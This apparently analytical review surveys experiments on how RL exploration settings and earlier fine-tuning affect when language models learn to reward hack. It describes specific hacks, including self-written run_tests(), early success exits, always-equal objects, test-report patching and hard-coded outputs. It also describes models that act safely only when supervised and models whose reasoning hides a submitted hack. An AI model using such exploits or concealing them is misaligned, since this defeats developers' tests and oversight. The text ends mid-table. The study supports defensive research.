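The 325 runs behind SimHack provide evidence that sampling more rollouts per prompt can make reward hacking take over in fewer training steps. The evidence on clip-higher is weaker, because the UK AI Security Institute raised the upper clipping limit and the group size together in the runs where its models learned to hack. There appears to be no published sweep of entropy or novelty bonuses that includes a count of exploits. The learning rate, prompt order and KL penalty also affected how fast hacking spread, which makes it harder to attribute a change in timing to exploration.

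### The SimHack runs

Deng and colleagues, of Google Research and the University of Illinois, trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on problems from LeetCode, a website for practicing programming. In 305 of the 325 runs, a model could earn full reward by writing its own run_tests(), and in the other 20, by passing only the examples printed in the prompt. The researchers labeled each of more than 19 million rollouts as correct, a hack or neither. They also varied model size, the number of rollouts per prompt, the learning rate, the KL penalty, and the choice and order of prompts across runs.

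They measure hacking onset, which they define as the first step at which half of the rollouts hack. If a run never reaches that share, they count its last step as the onset. Runs with the larger model lasted about 200 steps on average.

Runs with identical settings often had very different onsets. Deng and colleagues trained the larger model ten times with each of eight recipes, then repeatedly split each set of ten runs in half and compared the median onsets. The medians differed by 24% on average, and by 45% for the most variable recipe. Comparing two settings with one run each would therefore be unreliable unless the effect was very large.

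### More rollouts per prompt

Deng and colleagues found that reward hacking can start earlier when training uses more rollouts per prompt. They increased the number from 16 to 32 or 64, which, with the usual 16 prompts per step, raised the total from 256 rollouts per step to 512 or 1,024. Their explanation, which matches the waiting-time formula, is that a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack, which training can then reinforce.

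GRPO's normalization may add to this. If one rollout in a group of G earns reward through an exploit and all the others fail, its advantage is √(G − 1), which is 3.87 in a group of 16 and 7.94 in a group of 64. If the update averages over the group, that rollout has a weight of 1/64 in the larger group instead of 1/16, so it contributes about half as much. But the larger group is about four times as likely to contain a very rare exploit. On average, each step therefore reinforces such an exploit about twice as strongly as with a group of 16, and the same is true of a very rare honest solution.

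With larger groups, reward hacking can start at an earlier step but after more rollouts, because a step with 64 rollouts per prompt contains four times as much data as a step with 16. In the growth model from the previous section, an exploit with a base rate of 0.0001 took about 270 steps (69,000 rollouts) to become common with 256 rollouts per step, and about 95 steps (97,000 rollouts) with 1,024. A developer with a fixed number of rollouts could therefore see less hacking with larger groups.

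Deng and colleagues kept the sampling temperature at 0.7 and top-p at 0.95 throughout. With those settings, a model would never sample the one-in-a-thousand token from the earlier temperature example, however many rollouts it wrote. They therefore tested only how the number of rollouts affects exploits that remain reachable after top-p truncation. A higher temperature or top-p might have made other exploits reachable, which more rollouts could not do.

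Onset also reflects both discovery and amplification, so more rollouts could have led to an earlier first hack, faster growth after it, or both. The labels on individual rollouts would show when the first hack occurred in each run, but the paper analyzes only onset.

### A simulator for hacking onset

SimHack is the simulator that Deng and colleagues built to predict onset without running the full training. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At every simulated step it draws rollouts from these probabilities, normalizes their rewards within each group as GRPO does, and updates all prompts, including those outside the batch. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

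Δ_new = (1 + ηA)Δ + ηb

Here Δ is how much training has already changed the log-odds of a correct answer or a hack on one prompt, and η follows the learning rate. A and b depend on the rollouts in the batch. A strengthens or weakens a change already under way, while b can start a new one. The researchers fit the simulator to a few real runs to estimate how rollouts on one prompt affect other prompts.

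The simulator was fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, all with 16 rollouts per prompt and the same random prompt order. It then predicted the median onset of reward hacking for each of the eight recipes on the larger model, with an average error of 11.3%. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict the other five gave an error of 23.5%. The simulator also ranked the recipes more accurately, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real onsets, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs. It could do better because 100 simulated runs average out much of the chance variation that affects five real ones.

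Both errors were exactly zero for the one recipe with a lower learning rate. This would happen if none of its runs reached onset, since they would all be counted as reaching it at the last step. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs.

The researchers fitted the simulator only to runs with 16 rollouts per prompt. Its error was 19% for the recipe with 32 rollouts and 8% for the one with 64. In the simulator, extra rollouts change only which behaviors a step samples and how the rewards in a group compare. The small errors suggest that these two changes explain much of the effect of larger groups in the real runs.

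### Learning rate

The learning rate can determine whether an exploit spreads. SimHack's runs used a default of 0.00007. At 0.00003, hacks apparently never reached half of the rollouts before training ended. A lower learning rate also slows honest learning, so this doesn't show that it improves the balance between honest learning and hacking.

*Wrong the Same Way* reports a more controlled test on a transformer of about 100,000 parameters that multiplies single digits. For each of 64 problems, the verifier accepts the correct answer and one specific wrong answer. With only 100 possible answers, the researchers could compute the exact average update instead of estimating it from samples. Every accepted wrong answer therefore influences training from the first step, so the model doesn't have to discover it by sampling.

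The experiment covered five learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.03, with ten runs at each. When the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, the wrong answers' share of accepted answers fell in all ten runs at each of the three lowest rates. At each of the two highest rates, their share grew in all ten runs, and accuracy collapsed. When the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, that answer's average share rose by about 3 percentage points at a rate of 0.001 and by 60 points at 0.003.

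In the model, larger updates can turn a declining exploit into a growing one without any change in exploration, though it is far too small to show which learning rates are risky for a language model. Clip-higher also lets a single batch change some probabilities further, so if hacking started earlier with clip-higher, larger updates could be part of the reason. Comparing runs at several learning rates would help show whether larger updates in general had the same effect.

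### Initial hacking rate and prompt order

In SimHack's runs, the initial hacking rate poorly predicted when hacking would take off, perhaps partly because some hacks spread to other prompts more easily than others. When the grader checked only the printed examples, most of the early answers that passed the examples but failed the real tests were ordinary faulty programs. Answers that simply listed the expected outputs were much rarer but eventually dominated.

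Deng and colleagues used the fitted value of b to find the prompts on which a rewarded hack most increased hacking elsewhere. The highest-ranked prompt asks for the number of ways to color a grid. In their example, the model's program returned stored answers for three grid sizes and 0 for every other size. A model can use the same trick on almost any problem that includes example answers, whereas a faulty algorithm for coloring grids is of little use elsewhere.

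The order of the prompts had a large effect on when reward hacking began. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when there are few honest solutions to compete with a hack the model has already found. This fits the runs by Lyu and colleagues, in which exploits took hold more often on hard problems.

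The researchers then designed new prompt orders by hand, used the simulator to select four promising ones and trained real models on them. On average, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later than with four baseline orders. Before onset, the models also produced correct code without hacking more often, by a relative 4.7%. One baseline order was random, one put easy problems first, and the other two sorted the prompts by how often the untrained model hacked them. Since the average includes the easy-first order, the delay compared with a random order alone could be smaller.

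A fair test of an exploration setting therefore must keep the prompt order fixed. Among the eight recipes in SimHack's main evaluation, those with 32 and 64 rollouts per prompt share one random prompt order, but those with 16 rollouts at the same learning rate use other orders, so prompt order could explain part of any difference between 16 rollouts and the larger groups. The full collection covers 31 settings for the run_tests() loophole and may contain a closer comparison.

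### Raising the clipping limit and group size together

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) describes runs at the UK AI Security Institute meant to reproduce Anthropic's finding that a model can become misaligned in other ways after it learns to reward hack. They trained models with DAPO on competitive programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. The environment had three loopholes. A program could exit with a success code before the tests checked anything, return an object that counts as equal to everything, or add a file that changes failed tests to passes in the report.

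In some runs, the system prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. In others, the prompt did not mention them, and the researchers had first trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the hacks, such as invented news articles and blog posts.

Training on the documents taught the models about the hacks but gave them little tendency to hack. They mentioned the specific hacks in 25% to 30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with at most 7% for models not trained on the documents. On coding problems without hints, the models trained on the documents hacked very rarely, and the other models never did.

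Golechha and colleagues report that they "had to encourage exploration" before the document-trained models would learn to hack. They raised the upper clipping limit and the group size above the values in the prompted runs. Both Olmo 3 models (7 and 32 billion parameters) then learned to hack in both of their runs, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS models (20 and 120 billion parameters) didn't in either of theirs. The post doesn't give the old or new values of the two settings but refers readers to the released configurations.

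Golechha and colleagues did not test the larger group and the higher clipping limit separately. Either change could have been enough, because a larger group could help the model discover hacks and a higher limit could speed up their amplification. Training was asynchronous, so the rollouts came from a slightly older version of the model and clipping could affect even the first update on each batch. The researchers also switched to harder problems during the project, which helped them get more consistent hacking. Their result therefore shows that a recipe with more exploration produced hacking, but not how much either setting contributed.

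Exploration settings may not be enough to produce reward hacking if a model samples the hack too rarely. Because of a configuration error, the researchers also trained the document-trained models with a prompt that described the hacks. All four models learned to hack in those runs, including both GPT-OSS models. The GPT-OSS models could therefore learn the hacks, but may have sampled them too rarely without the description.

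The wording of the prompt also changed when the model learned to hack. In six runs with the smaller Olmo model, Golechha and colleagues varied only the end of the system prompt. The model learned to hack in every run, but earliest when the prompt encouraged hacking. This supports the idea that a higher base rate of hacking leads to earlier hacking, although a prompt can also change how the model approaches the task in other ways.

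### The same exploits in other training setups

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used the same three kinds of loophole with four other models: two Qwen2.5-Coder models, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. They sampled 16 rollouts per prompt when the system prompt described the hacks, and 32 when the model knew of them only from synthetic documents. All four models learned to hack in both settings, but the smaller Qwen model adopted its main hack later and less often in the synthetic-document setting. The sampling temperature was 1.0 with no top-p truncation, which made rare choices easier to sample than in SimHack's runs.

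These results fit the idea that rarer hacks need larger groups, but they don't test it. The document-trained runs also used a KL penalty and started from different checkpoints. Hu and colleagues report no document-trained runs with 16 rollouts per prompt, and they don't mention raising the upper clipping limit for the document-trained runs.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of coding environments. They say that both models found their first hacks fairly easily. GPT-OSS-120B, which had failed to learn a different set of hacks from documents alone at the UK AI Security Institute, eventually learned without any documents to replace the program that runs shell commands with one that always reports success. Yudelson and Ivanov used a sequence of environments to encourage exploration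 and did not use a KL penalty, but they did not run a comparison that changed either choice.

The different result for the same model suggests that the environment matters a lot. Yudelson and Ivanov offered the model many more ways to cheat, some as simple as reading an expected output or editing a test. Even so, in one of their environments, based on repairing real software, Kimi K2.5 never found a hack.

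A model may also miss the hack that researchers planted because it finds an easier one. In *Research note on negated reward hacking*, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model learned about certain hacks from synthetic documents before GRPO training. During that training, it ignored those hacks and hard-coded the answers to the test cases. Counting only the planted hacks would have made this look like a failure of exploration. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, across many variations of training, models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers explicitly prompted them to look for hacks.

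### Weaker and stronger KL penalties

Golechha and colleagues varied the KL penalty more systematically than clipping or group size. They trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model with coefficients of 0, 0.005, 0.02 and 0.1, using several styles of prompt to describe the hacks. A weaker penalty led to faster hacking.

This is expected, because the penalty slows the amplification of any behavior that was rare in the reference model. If training reaches its optimum, a penalty with coefficient β multiplies the reference model's odds of a rewarded answer over an unrewarded one by exp(r/β), where r is the difference in reward. With r = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. If no other answer earned a reward, an exploit with a base rate of one in a thousand would rise to 96% of answers, but one with a base rate of one in a million would reach only 2%. With β = 0.02, either exploit would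 rise to almost all answers.

GRPO normalizes rewards, which changes the effective value of r, so these percentages are only a rough guide. They suggest that penalties of the size Golechha and colleagues tested would mostly delay a fairly common exploit rather than prevent it.

For a very rare exploit, the KL penalty could have the opposite effect early in training. If updates on other answers push the exploit below its base rate, the penalty pulls it back up, so the model can still discover it. The sweep couldn't show this effect. Its prompts described the hacks, which probably made them easy to sample from the start, so it mainly measured how much training amplified them.

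The smaller Olmo model didn't follow the trend consistently. In the main set of prompted runs, it learned to hack with a KL penalty but not without one. In another pair of runs, its hacking rates were similar at KL coefficients of 0 and 0.02. A commenter trying to reproduce the work reported that the model hacked in all rollouts after 300 steps without a penalty. Differences between runs or setups can evidently outweigh the effect of the penalty.

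A stronger KL penalty may also make hacks harder to detect. At a coefficient of 0.02, the Olmo models often described an honest attempt in their reasoning and then submitted a hack. Without the penalty, their reasoning mentioned the hack more often. Developers who use the penalty to slow reward hacking could therefore underestimate how often a model hacks if they detect hacks by reading its reasoning.

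In some long runs, the model learned to hack, lost the behavior and then learned it again. In the clearest example, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to hack, its reward then fell almost to zero, and hacking returned more robustly with further training. Golechha and colleagues have no explanation for this pattern. Wu and Tang also observed a rebound, but the early hacks in their case had mostly failed. The Olmo model's hacks had already earned high rewards, so the collapse may have been a general failure of training. An experiment that records only when hacking first reaches half of the rollouts will miss both the collapse and the return.

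### Clipping, entropy and novelty bonuses

The upper clipping limit, the coefficient of an entropy bonus and the size of a novelty bonus are settings designed specifically to preserve exploration, but no published experiment seems to have varied any of them by itself and measured exploits.

The nearest test of clipping is in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025). The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model for 50 steps on grade-school mathematics while randomly changing some of the verifier's verdicts. The error rates for the two kinds of mistake were 10% and 20% at the lowest noise level and 30% and 40% at the highest. Without any correction for the noise, accuracy was:

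| Clipping rule | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 51.3% | 47.0% | 41.8% |
| DAPO's limits | 57.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| PPO's limits | 57.0% | 53.8% | 48.5% |
| Very tight limits | 50.3% | 43.6% | 34.4% |

DAPO's clipping limits, which include clip-higher, gave almost the same accuracy as the standard limits of proximal policy optimization (PPO). But the experiment measured only accuracy, and the verifier's errors were random, with no pattern that a model could learn to exploit. A verifier with a consistent loophole could give a different result.

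Researchers could test this directly in the SimHack environment by running all four combinations of group size (small or large) and upper clipping limit (ordinary or raised). If they recorded both the first rewarded hack and hacking onset, they could also see whether each setting affected discovery, amplification or both. They could then add an entropy or novelty bonus as a further condition, keeping everything else unchanged.

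Such a test would need many runs because onset varies widely between them. Differences between sets of five SimHack runs imply that the onsets of individual runs have a standard deviation of roughly 45% of their average, if they are approximately normally distributed. In the growth model, clip-higher shortened the time for an exploit to become common by about a quarter, from 270 to 200 steps. For a difference of that size to be twice its standard error, researchers would need about 20 runs with each clipping limit. Those 40 runs would take about 530 GPU-hours with the 0.6-billion-parameter model, compared with the roughly 9,000 that Deng and colleagues used for their full collection.

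## Training runs in which more exploration did not bring exploits sooner

More exploration can fail to bring exploits sooner for two opposite reasons. In some environments, the exploit is the first successful behavior a model finds, so more exploration can only help it find something else. In others, the model produces the exploit so rarely that it doesn't find it during a run with ordinary exploration settings. The experiments below include both cases and suggest that what a model learned before reinforcement learning can matter more than how much it explores.

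### A shortcut that models found first

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small grid puzzles for testing the safety of learning agents. Each puzzle has a reward that the agent observes and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapted the puzzles for language models. The model reads the grid as text and chooses one move at a time, for up to 50 moves. The prompt lists the four possible moves but doesn't explain the goal or the rewards.

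In the puzzle Absent Supervisor, the agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each step. The shortest route crosses a tile with a 30-point penalty. The hidden score always includes this penalty, but the observed reward includes it only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes. Without the supervisor, the shortcut earns 47 points in observed reward and 17 on the hidden score, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026). The best possible score on a safe route is about 40.

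Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on this puzzle, using GRPO with groups of four. The models soon learned to take the shortcut. In the two smallest, the observed reward rose sharply while the hidden score stayed near zero. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models were already so good at reading the grid and heading for the nearest reward that they settled on the shortcut before finding the safe route.

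The models' scores before training don't fit this explanation well. All four were close to the lowest possible score, and the smallest model averaged exactly −50 with every random seed, which means it never reached the goal. The models therefore weren't in the habit of taking the shortcut before training. The first successful episodes probably used it because it was the shortest way to the goal.

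Several changes meant to increase exploration failed to help:

- An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 led to the same strategies as no bonus. At 0.1, the model wrote incoherent text and its reward swung between large negative values.
- A prompt that told the model to consider unvisited areas and to question the obvious move produced more varied routes at first. Once the model found the shortcut, it settled on it as before, only later.
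- Showing the model its last ten moves instead of two made no difference.

Comparing individual moves made from the same position, instead of whole episodes, led to the same result. Çağatan and Zhao tested only two entropy coefficients, one ten times the other, and did not vary the sampling temperature or the group size.

They suggest that the entropy bonus failed because it varies single tokens, whereas leaving the shortcut requires a sequence of different moves. If the safe route needs five unusual moves in a row and the model makes each with probability 0.1, it would take the route once in 100,000 episodes. Doubling the probability of each unusual move would make the route 32 times as likely, but it would also add mistakes everywhere else.

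### Whether the reward favors leaving the exploit

Finding the safe route would not have been enough in Absent Supervisor, because the observed reward favors the shortcut whenever the supervisor is away. If the safe route earns 40 points, the average scores for three policies are:

| Policy | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the shortcut | 32 | 17 |
| Take the shortcut only when unsupervised | 43.5 | 28.5 |
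| Always take the safe route | 40 | 40 |

A model that always takes the shortcut can improve its reward by exploring, but the best policy it can find is to behave safely only under supervision, which is the failure the puzzle was designed to detect.

The 14-billion-parameter model seems to have moved in this direction. Its observed reward reached about 40 and its hidden score about 25. The shortcut never earns more than 17 on the hidden score, so the model must have taken a safe route in some episodes. In two of three runs, the seven-billion-parameter model reached about 25 and 10, which is closer to what a model would score if it always took the shortcut and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Çağatan and Zhao write that the gap between the two scores narrowed in the largest model, but these figures give a gap of about 15 points for both models. A gap of that size is what one would expect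 if both models crossed the penalty tile in every unsupervised episode.

In a second puzzle, Boat Race, the observed reward gives a model even less reason to change strategy. The agent should complete laps around a square track. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes a reward of 3 points for entering an arrow tile in the right direction and a penalty of 1 point for every step. A lap takes eight steps, crosses four arrows and earns 4 points. Stepping onto one arrow and back takes two steps and earns 1 point. Both strategies average half a point per step, or 25 points in 50 steps.

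The trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters stepped back and forth, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, without this training, completed laps and earned an observed reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. Completing laps, which Çağatan and Zhao call the globally optimal policy, is optimal only for the hidden score. A model that discovered laps would have had almost no incentive to prefer them, because the observed rewards were so close.

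Leike and colleagues expected this kind of failure. They tested two earlier reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learned to collect the observed reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score because, they explained, the algorithms had no mechanism for dealing with a difference between the two. Exploration can't solve this problem because it comes from the reward.

A third puzzle, Island Navigation, is a better test of exploration because its observed reward and hidden score are the same. The agent has to reach a goal on an island without entering the water. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode early and lost fewer points than wandering around. Reaching the goal would have earned about 45 points. In a group of four episodes where one reached the goal and the other three ended equally early in the water, the successful episode would have had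 an advantage of +1.73, so training would have reinforced it strongly.

The models needed more exploration here than the 0.01 entropy bonus provided. The 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal in one run but not consistently across seeds. Walking into the water earns a poor reward, so it isn't an exploit in the usual sense, but it shows that a model can get stuck on a bad strategy even when the verifier would reward a better one.

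### Copying a search query

Exploration did help in a search experiment where the better behavior also earned more reward. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to rewrite search queries, using as the reward a score from 0 to 1 for how well the top ten results matched the relevant documents. When they reproduced earlier methods, the models learned to copy the original query unchanged.

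On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents, the original queries scored 0.663, while rewrites by the untrained Qwen3-4B averaged 0.637. A typical early rewrite therefore made the results worse, so training would favor copying the original query on average. But better rewrites were possible, since those by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored 0.712.

An earlier method's prompt had told the model to keep the query if it couldn't find a better one. Wang and colleagues replaced this instruction with encouragement to try alternatives, and then added a penalty for exact copies:

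| Training condition | Retrieval score | Queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows the original query | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Prompt encourages alternatives | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| Prompt encourages alternatives, penalty for copying | 0.692 | 99.8% |

The new prompt accounts for the whole improvement. Wang and colleagues describe the penalty as critical, but adding it left the score almost unchanged. They did not test it with the old prompt, where it might have made more difference. They give its size as 0.02 in the ablation and 0.05 elsewhere in the paper. The penalty applies only to exact copies, so a model could avoid it by changing a single word. The share of changed queries may therefore overstate how much the model explored.

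Copying is also a mild exploit, because the reward measures how useful the search results are, and for some queries the original wording may be the best choice. The experiment is still worth comparing with Absent Supervisor, since both used a prompt to encourage exploration. The model in the search task kept using the alternatives to copying, which could earn a higher reward. In Absent Supervisor, the model returned to the shortcut, which earned the most whenever the supervisor was away.

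The search experiment doesn't show that a higher temperature or an entropy bonus would have had the same effect. The new prompt removed an instruction that made copying more likely from the start, so it changed the model's initial behavior as well as the amount of exploration.

### Exploits that Qwen3 models rarely learned

The research group EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit, but its models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to. Each type of exploit had its own faulty verifier, and a secure verifier checked whether a solution was correct. Some exploits were as simple as adding a particular comment to the code. The problem descriptions contained hints from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

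EleutherAI mainly trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It tried single attempts, repeated attempts with feedback, different mixtures of exploits and different training settings. In an example run, the gap between rewards from the faulty and secure verifiers grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Even this gap overstates the hacking, because many of the answers that caused it were genuine but incorrect attempts that passed weak tests.

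The post does not list each run's settings, so it can't show that a particular exploration method had no effect. It does suggest that asking for the exploit directly worked better than varying ordinary training settings.

EleutherAI then used fine-tuning to separate the ability to hack from the tendency to hack. It trained models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B both found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, the GPT-OSS model still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while the Qwen model did so in fewer than 5%.

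Smaller Qwen3 models readily learned to hack in the SimHack environment, so this isn't a general resistance to hacking in Qwen3 models. GPT-OSS-120B also varied between environments. It hacked reliably in Yudelson and Ivanov's experiments but not in the UK AI Security Institute's document-trained runs.

EleutherAI later released *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on documents about reward hacking, including nearly 3,000 about the exploits in EleutherAI's own coding problems. Before reinforcement learning, when given a prompt that asked it to hack and described the faulty verifier, the model used exploits at a rate of 2.1%, compared with 0.9% for the original Qwen3-8B. Its exploits were concentrated in the three types that the original already produced, so the documents made familiar exploits more common without teaching the model to use the other types.

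When EleutherAI trained this model with GRPO on problems rich in those three types, the model used exploits almost all the time within tens of steps. When those types made up a smaller share of the training set, hacking did not become common in the same model. The documents also lowered the share of problems solved honestly from 15.3% to 7.9%, which may have helped exploits spread by leaving fewer honest solutions to compete with them.

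A general invitation to seek reward may be less effective than a request for a particular exploit. Prime Intellect told models that they could optimize for any scoring pattern, but did not mention the secretly rewarded word "silver". The one-billion-parameter model's use of the word rose sharply at step 51, compared with step 64 without the invitation. The three-billion-parameter model learned to use the word at step 66 without the invitation, but did not learn to use it within 100 steps when invited. These appear to be single runs, but they give little reason to think that encouraging exploration reliably leads a model to a specific exploit.

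### Earlier training compared with exploration settings

*Countdown-Code* provides stronger evidence about the role of earlier training. In its task, the model must combine several given numbers into a calculation that gives a target number. It can also earn the reward by changing the numbers or the target, or by rewriting the function that checks the answer. A separate check against the original problem shows whether the answer is correct.

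When reinforcement learning was the only additional training, two of eight models learned to hack, and the other six became better at the task itself. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 190 (1.2%) contained hacks that had passed the faulty check. Two of the six, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, then began hacking within 100 steps, and their hacking rates peaked at 80% to 90%. Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero after the same fine-tuning, so exposure to hacks was not enough to make every model hack.

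A control run shows that the hacks in the fine-tuning data caused the change in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers removed the hacks and repeated the reinforcement learning with the same loophole and exploration settings, so only the starting model differed. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the problems correctly.

The fine-tuning data also influenced which exploit the model learned. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, almost all of Qwen2.5-7B's hacks rewrote the checking function. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach.

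Another experiment used 2,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. In all three small models tested, hacking rose most slowly when 5% of the examples were hacks. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share of hacks seems to have mattered more than their number. Its hacking rate stayed below 20% with about 190 hacks among 15,599 examples but reached about 80% with 100 hacks among 2,000.

Honest examples may have made some models less likely to hack. Qwen2.5-3B hacked in about 60% of answers after reinforcement learning alone. When the researchers first fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples, 5% of them hacks, its hack rate levelled off at about 19%. The other 95% taught it to solve the problems, which would have made honest solutions more common than hacks early in reinforcement learning. The two rates come from different evaluations, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

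Lyu and colleagues ran a similar control with settings that favored exploration: clip-higher, a temperature of 1.0, no top-p truncation and no KL penalty. In three runs where they had not planted exploits through fine-tuning, no exploit took hold within 300 steps, whereas an exploit took hold in all three matching runs with planted exploits.

In another run without planted exploits, the model produced five exploit answers in 76,800 rollouts. In the main runs, each exploit that took hold had first earned at least 234 rewards. If the rate of exploit answers had stayed the same, four times as many rollouts would have produced about 20, far too few for an exploit to take hold.

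Exploration settings could still matter, because these comparisons set them against much larger changes in earlier training. Planting an exploit in 4% of the fine-tuning examples made it several hundred times as common as all 14 types of exploit combined had been in the original model. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 makes a one-in-ten-thousand token about five times as likely. A smaller change in the starting model might matter no more than a change in temperature.

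### When to expect each effect

The direction depends on which behavior is rare and which one earns more reward. Consider a model that already uses an exploit in nearly every answer, so that a group of 16 contains 15 exploits and one honest solution. If each exploit earns a reward of 1, the advantages are:

| Reward for the honest solution | Advantage of the honest solution | Advantage of each exploit |
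|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −3.87 | +0.26 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |

Exploration determines how often honest solutions appear in a group. Extra exploration should help the model abandon the exploit if honest solutions earn more reward than exploits, but if they earn less, training suppresses them whenever they appear.

Most coding verifiers correspond to the middle row, because they give a passing program the same reward however it passes. More exploration would then do little to remove an established exploit. If some other answers in the group fail, exploits still gain more than honest solutions because they are more common. Honest solutions can gain ground if the exploit sometimes fails, as in Egashira and colleagues' experiment with a less consistent verifier.

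When honest solutions are common and the exploit is rare, more exploration should instead bring the exploit sooner, provided the model can sample it often enough and some honest attempts fail. If the exploit is extremely rare, an ordinary increase in exploration may have no visible effect.

Lyu and colleagues planted two exploits in four of their runs. The more common one became dominant first, although the judge accepted the other more often. In three of these runs, the second exploit replaced the first by step 300. In the fourth, the model had stopped producing the second exploit, so the first remained dominant even though the judge accepted it only 61% of the time in tests, compared with 90% for the second. More exploration might have kept the second exploit available, but the model would then have switched to this more reliable exploit.

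## Finding exploits without reinforcing them

Before training, a developer can search for exploits without reinforcing them, because sampling alone doesn't change the model's weights. A search of practical size will miss very rare exploits, so some may still turn up during training. The developer can then penalize rollouts that a monitor flags as exploits or leave them out of the update, and can use gradient regularization to limit the update itself. In experiments, penalizing flagged rollouts stopped hacking more often than leaving them out, but inaccurate monitors also made models worse at coding.

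### How many samples an audit needs

The simplest audit samples answers from the untrained model and counts the exploits. If an exploit has base rate p, n independent samples contain none with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing the exploit at least once:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one exploit, an auditor needs 299 samples if the base rate is one in a hundred, 2,995 if it is one in a thousand and about 3 million if it is one in a million. If the auditor finds no exploits in n samples, the base rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

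This bound is weak given the size of a training run. A run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts each has 51,200 rollouts. If an audit of 3,000 samples finds no exploits, the base rate could still be 0.1%, and the run would contain about 51 exploits even if training never made them more likely. To show that the run would contain fewer than one on average, the audit would have to find none in about 153,600 samples, three times the number of rollouts in the run.

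An audit can explore more than training does. If an exploit depends on a token with a probability of one in ten thousand, sampling at a temperature of 1.2 would reduce the number of samples the audit needs from about 30,000 to 6,500. The hotter samples would show that the exploit exists, but it would appear in them more often than it does at the training temperature.

Some exploits are common enough for a modest audit to find. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) studied the same run_tests() loophole as SimHack. Before training, Qwen3-4B exploited or tried to exploit this loophole in 0.09% of answers, so about 3,300 samples would probably have revealed it. Without countermeasures, the model learned to hack in every run, after about 80 to 100 steps.

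### Asking a model to find exploits

An auditor can also ask a capable model to look for exploits. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three frontier models did this on 1,860 tasks for agents that work in a computer terminal, and found exploits in 22% of the tasks without seeing the verifiers' code.

A single search can miss exploitable tasks. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found exploits in 28 or 29 of 49 tasks in each of three runs, but in 35 tasks in the three runs combined. The results also need to be checked against a correct solution, because 31% of the passing "exploits" were the correct fix when the model could not see any of the reference solution.

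A directed search shows which exploits are possible but not how often the model being trained would produce them. An exploit that a stronger model finds on request might have a base rate of one in a billion, in which case the model being trained would be unlikely to find it.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can estimate a very small probability with fewer samples. It draws from a different distribution, in which the event is more common, and corrects for the difference. In 2026, EleutherAI tested whether this could give early warning of exploits in its coding problems. For one problem, the estimate is

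p̂ = (1/m) Σ E_i × p(y_i) / q(y_i)

Here y_i is the opening of a chain of reasoning, q(y_i) is the probability that a helper model writes it, and p(y_i) is the probability that the model under study writes it. The model under study continues from that opening, and E_i is 1 if the result is an exploit and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over m attempts. If the helper writes an opening one time in ten and the model under study writes it one time in a million, an exploit that follows gets a weight of 0.00001.

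The helper was a copy of the studied model, GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuned to give exploits without reasoning first. EleutherAI then let it reason and used the first words of that reasoning as openings. At the first checkpoint, its five-word openings led to exploits in 4.1% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for openings by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The studied model was also typically about 400,000 times as likely to write the helper's openings as Claude's.

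EleutherAI compared the estimates with direct sampling at successive checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Importance sampling | Direct sampling |
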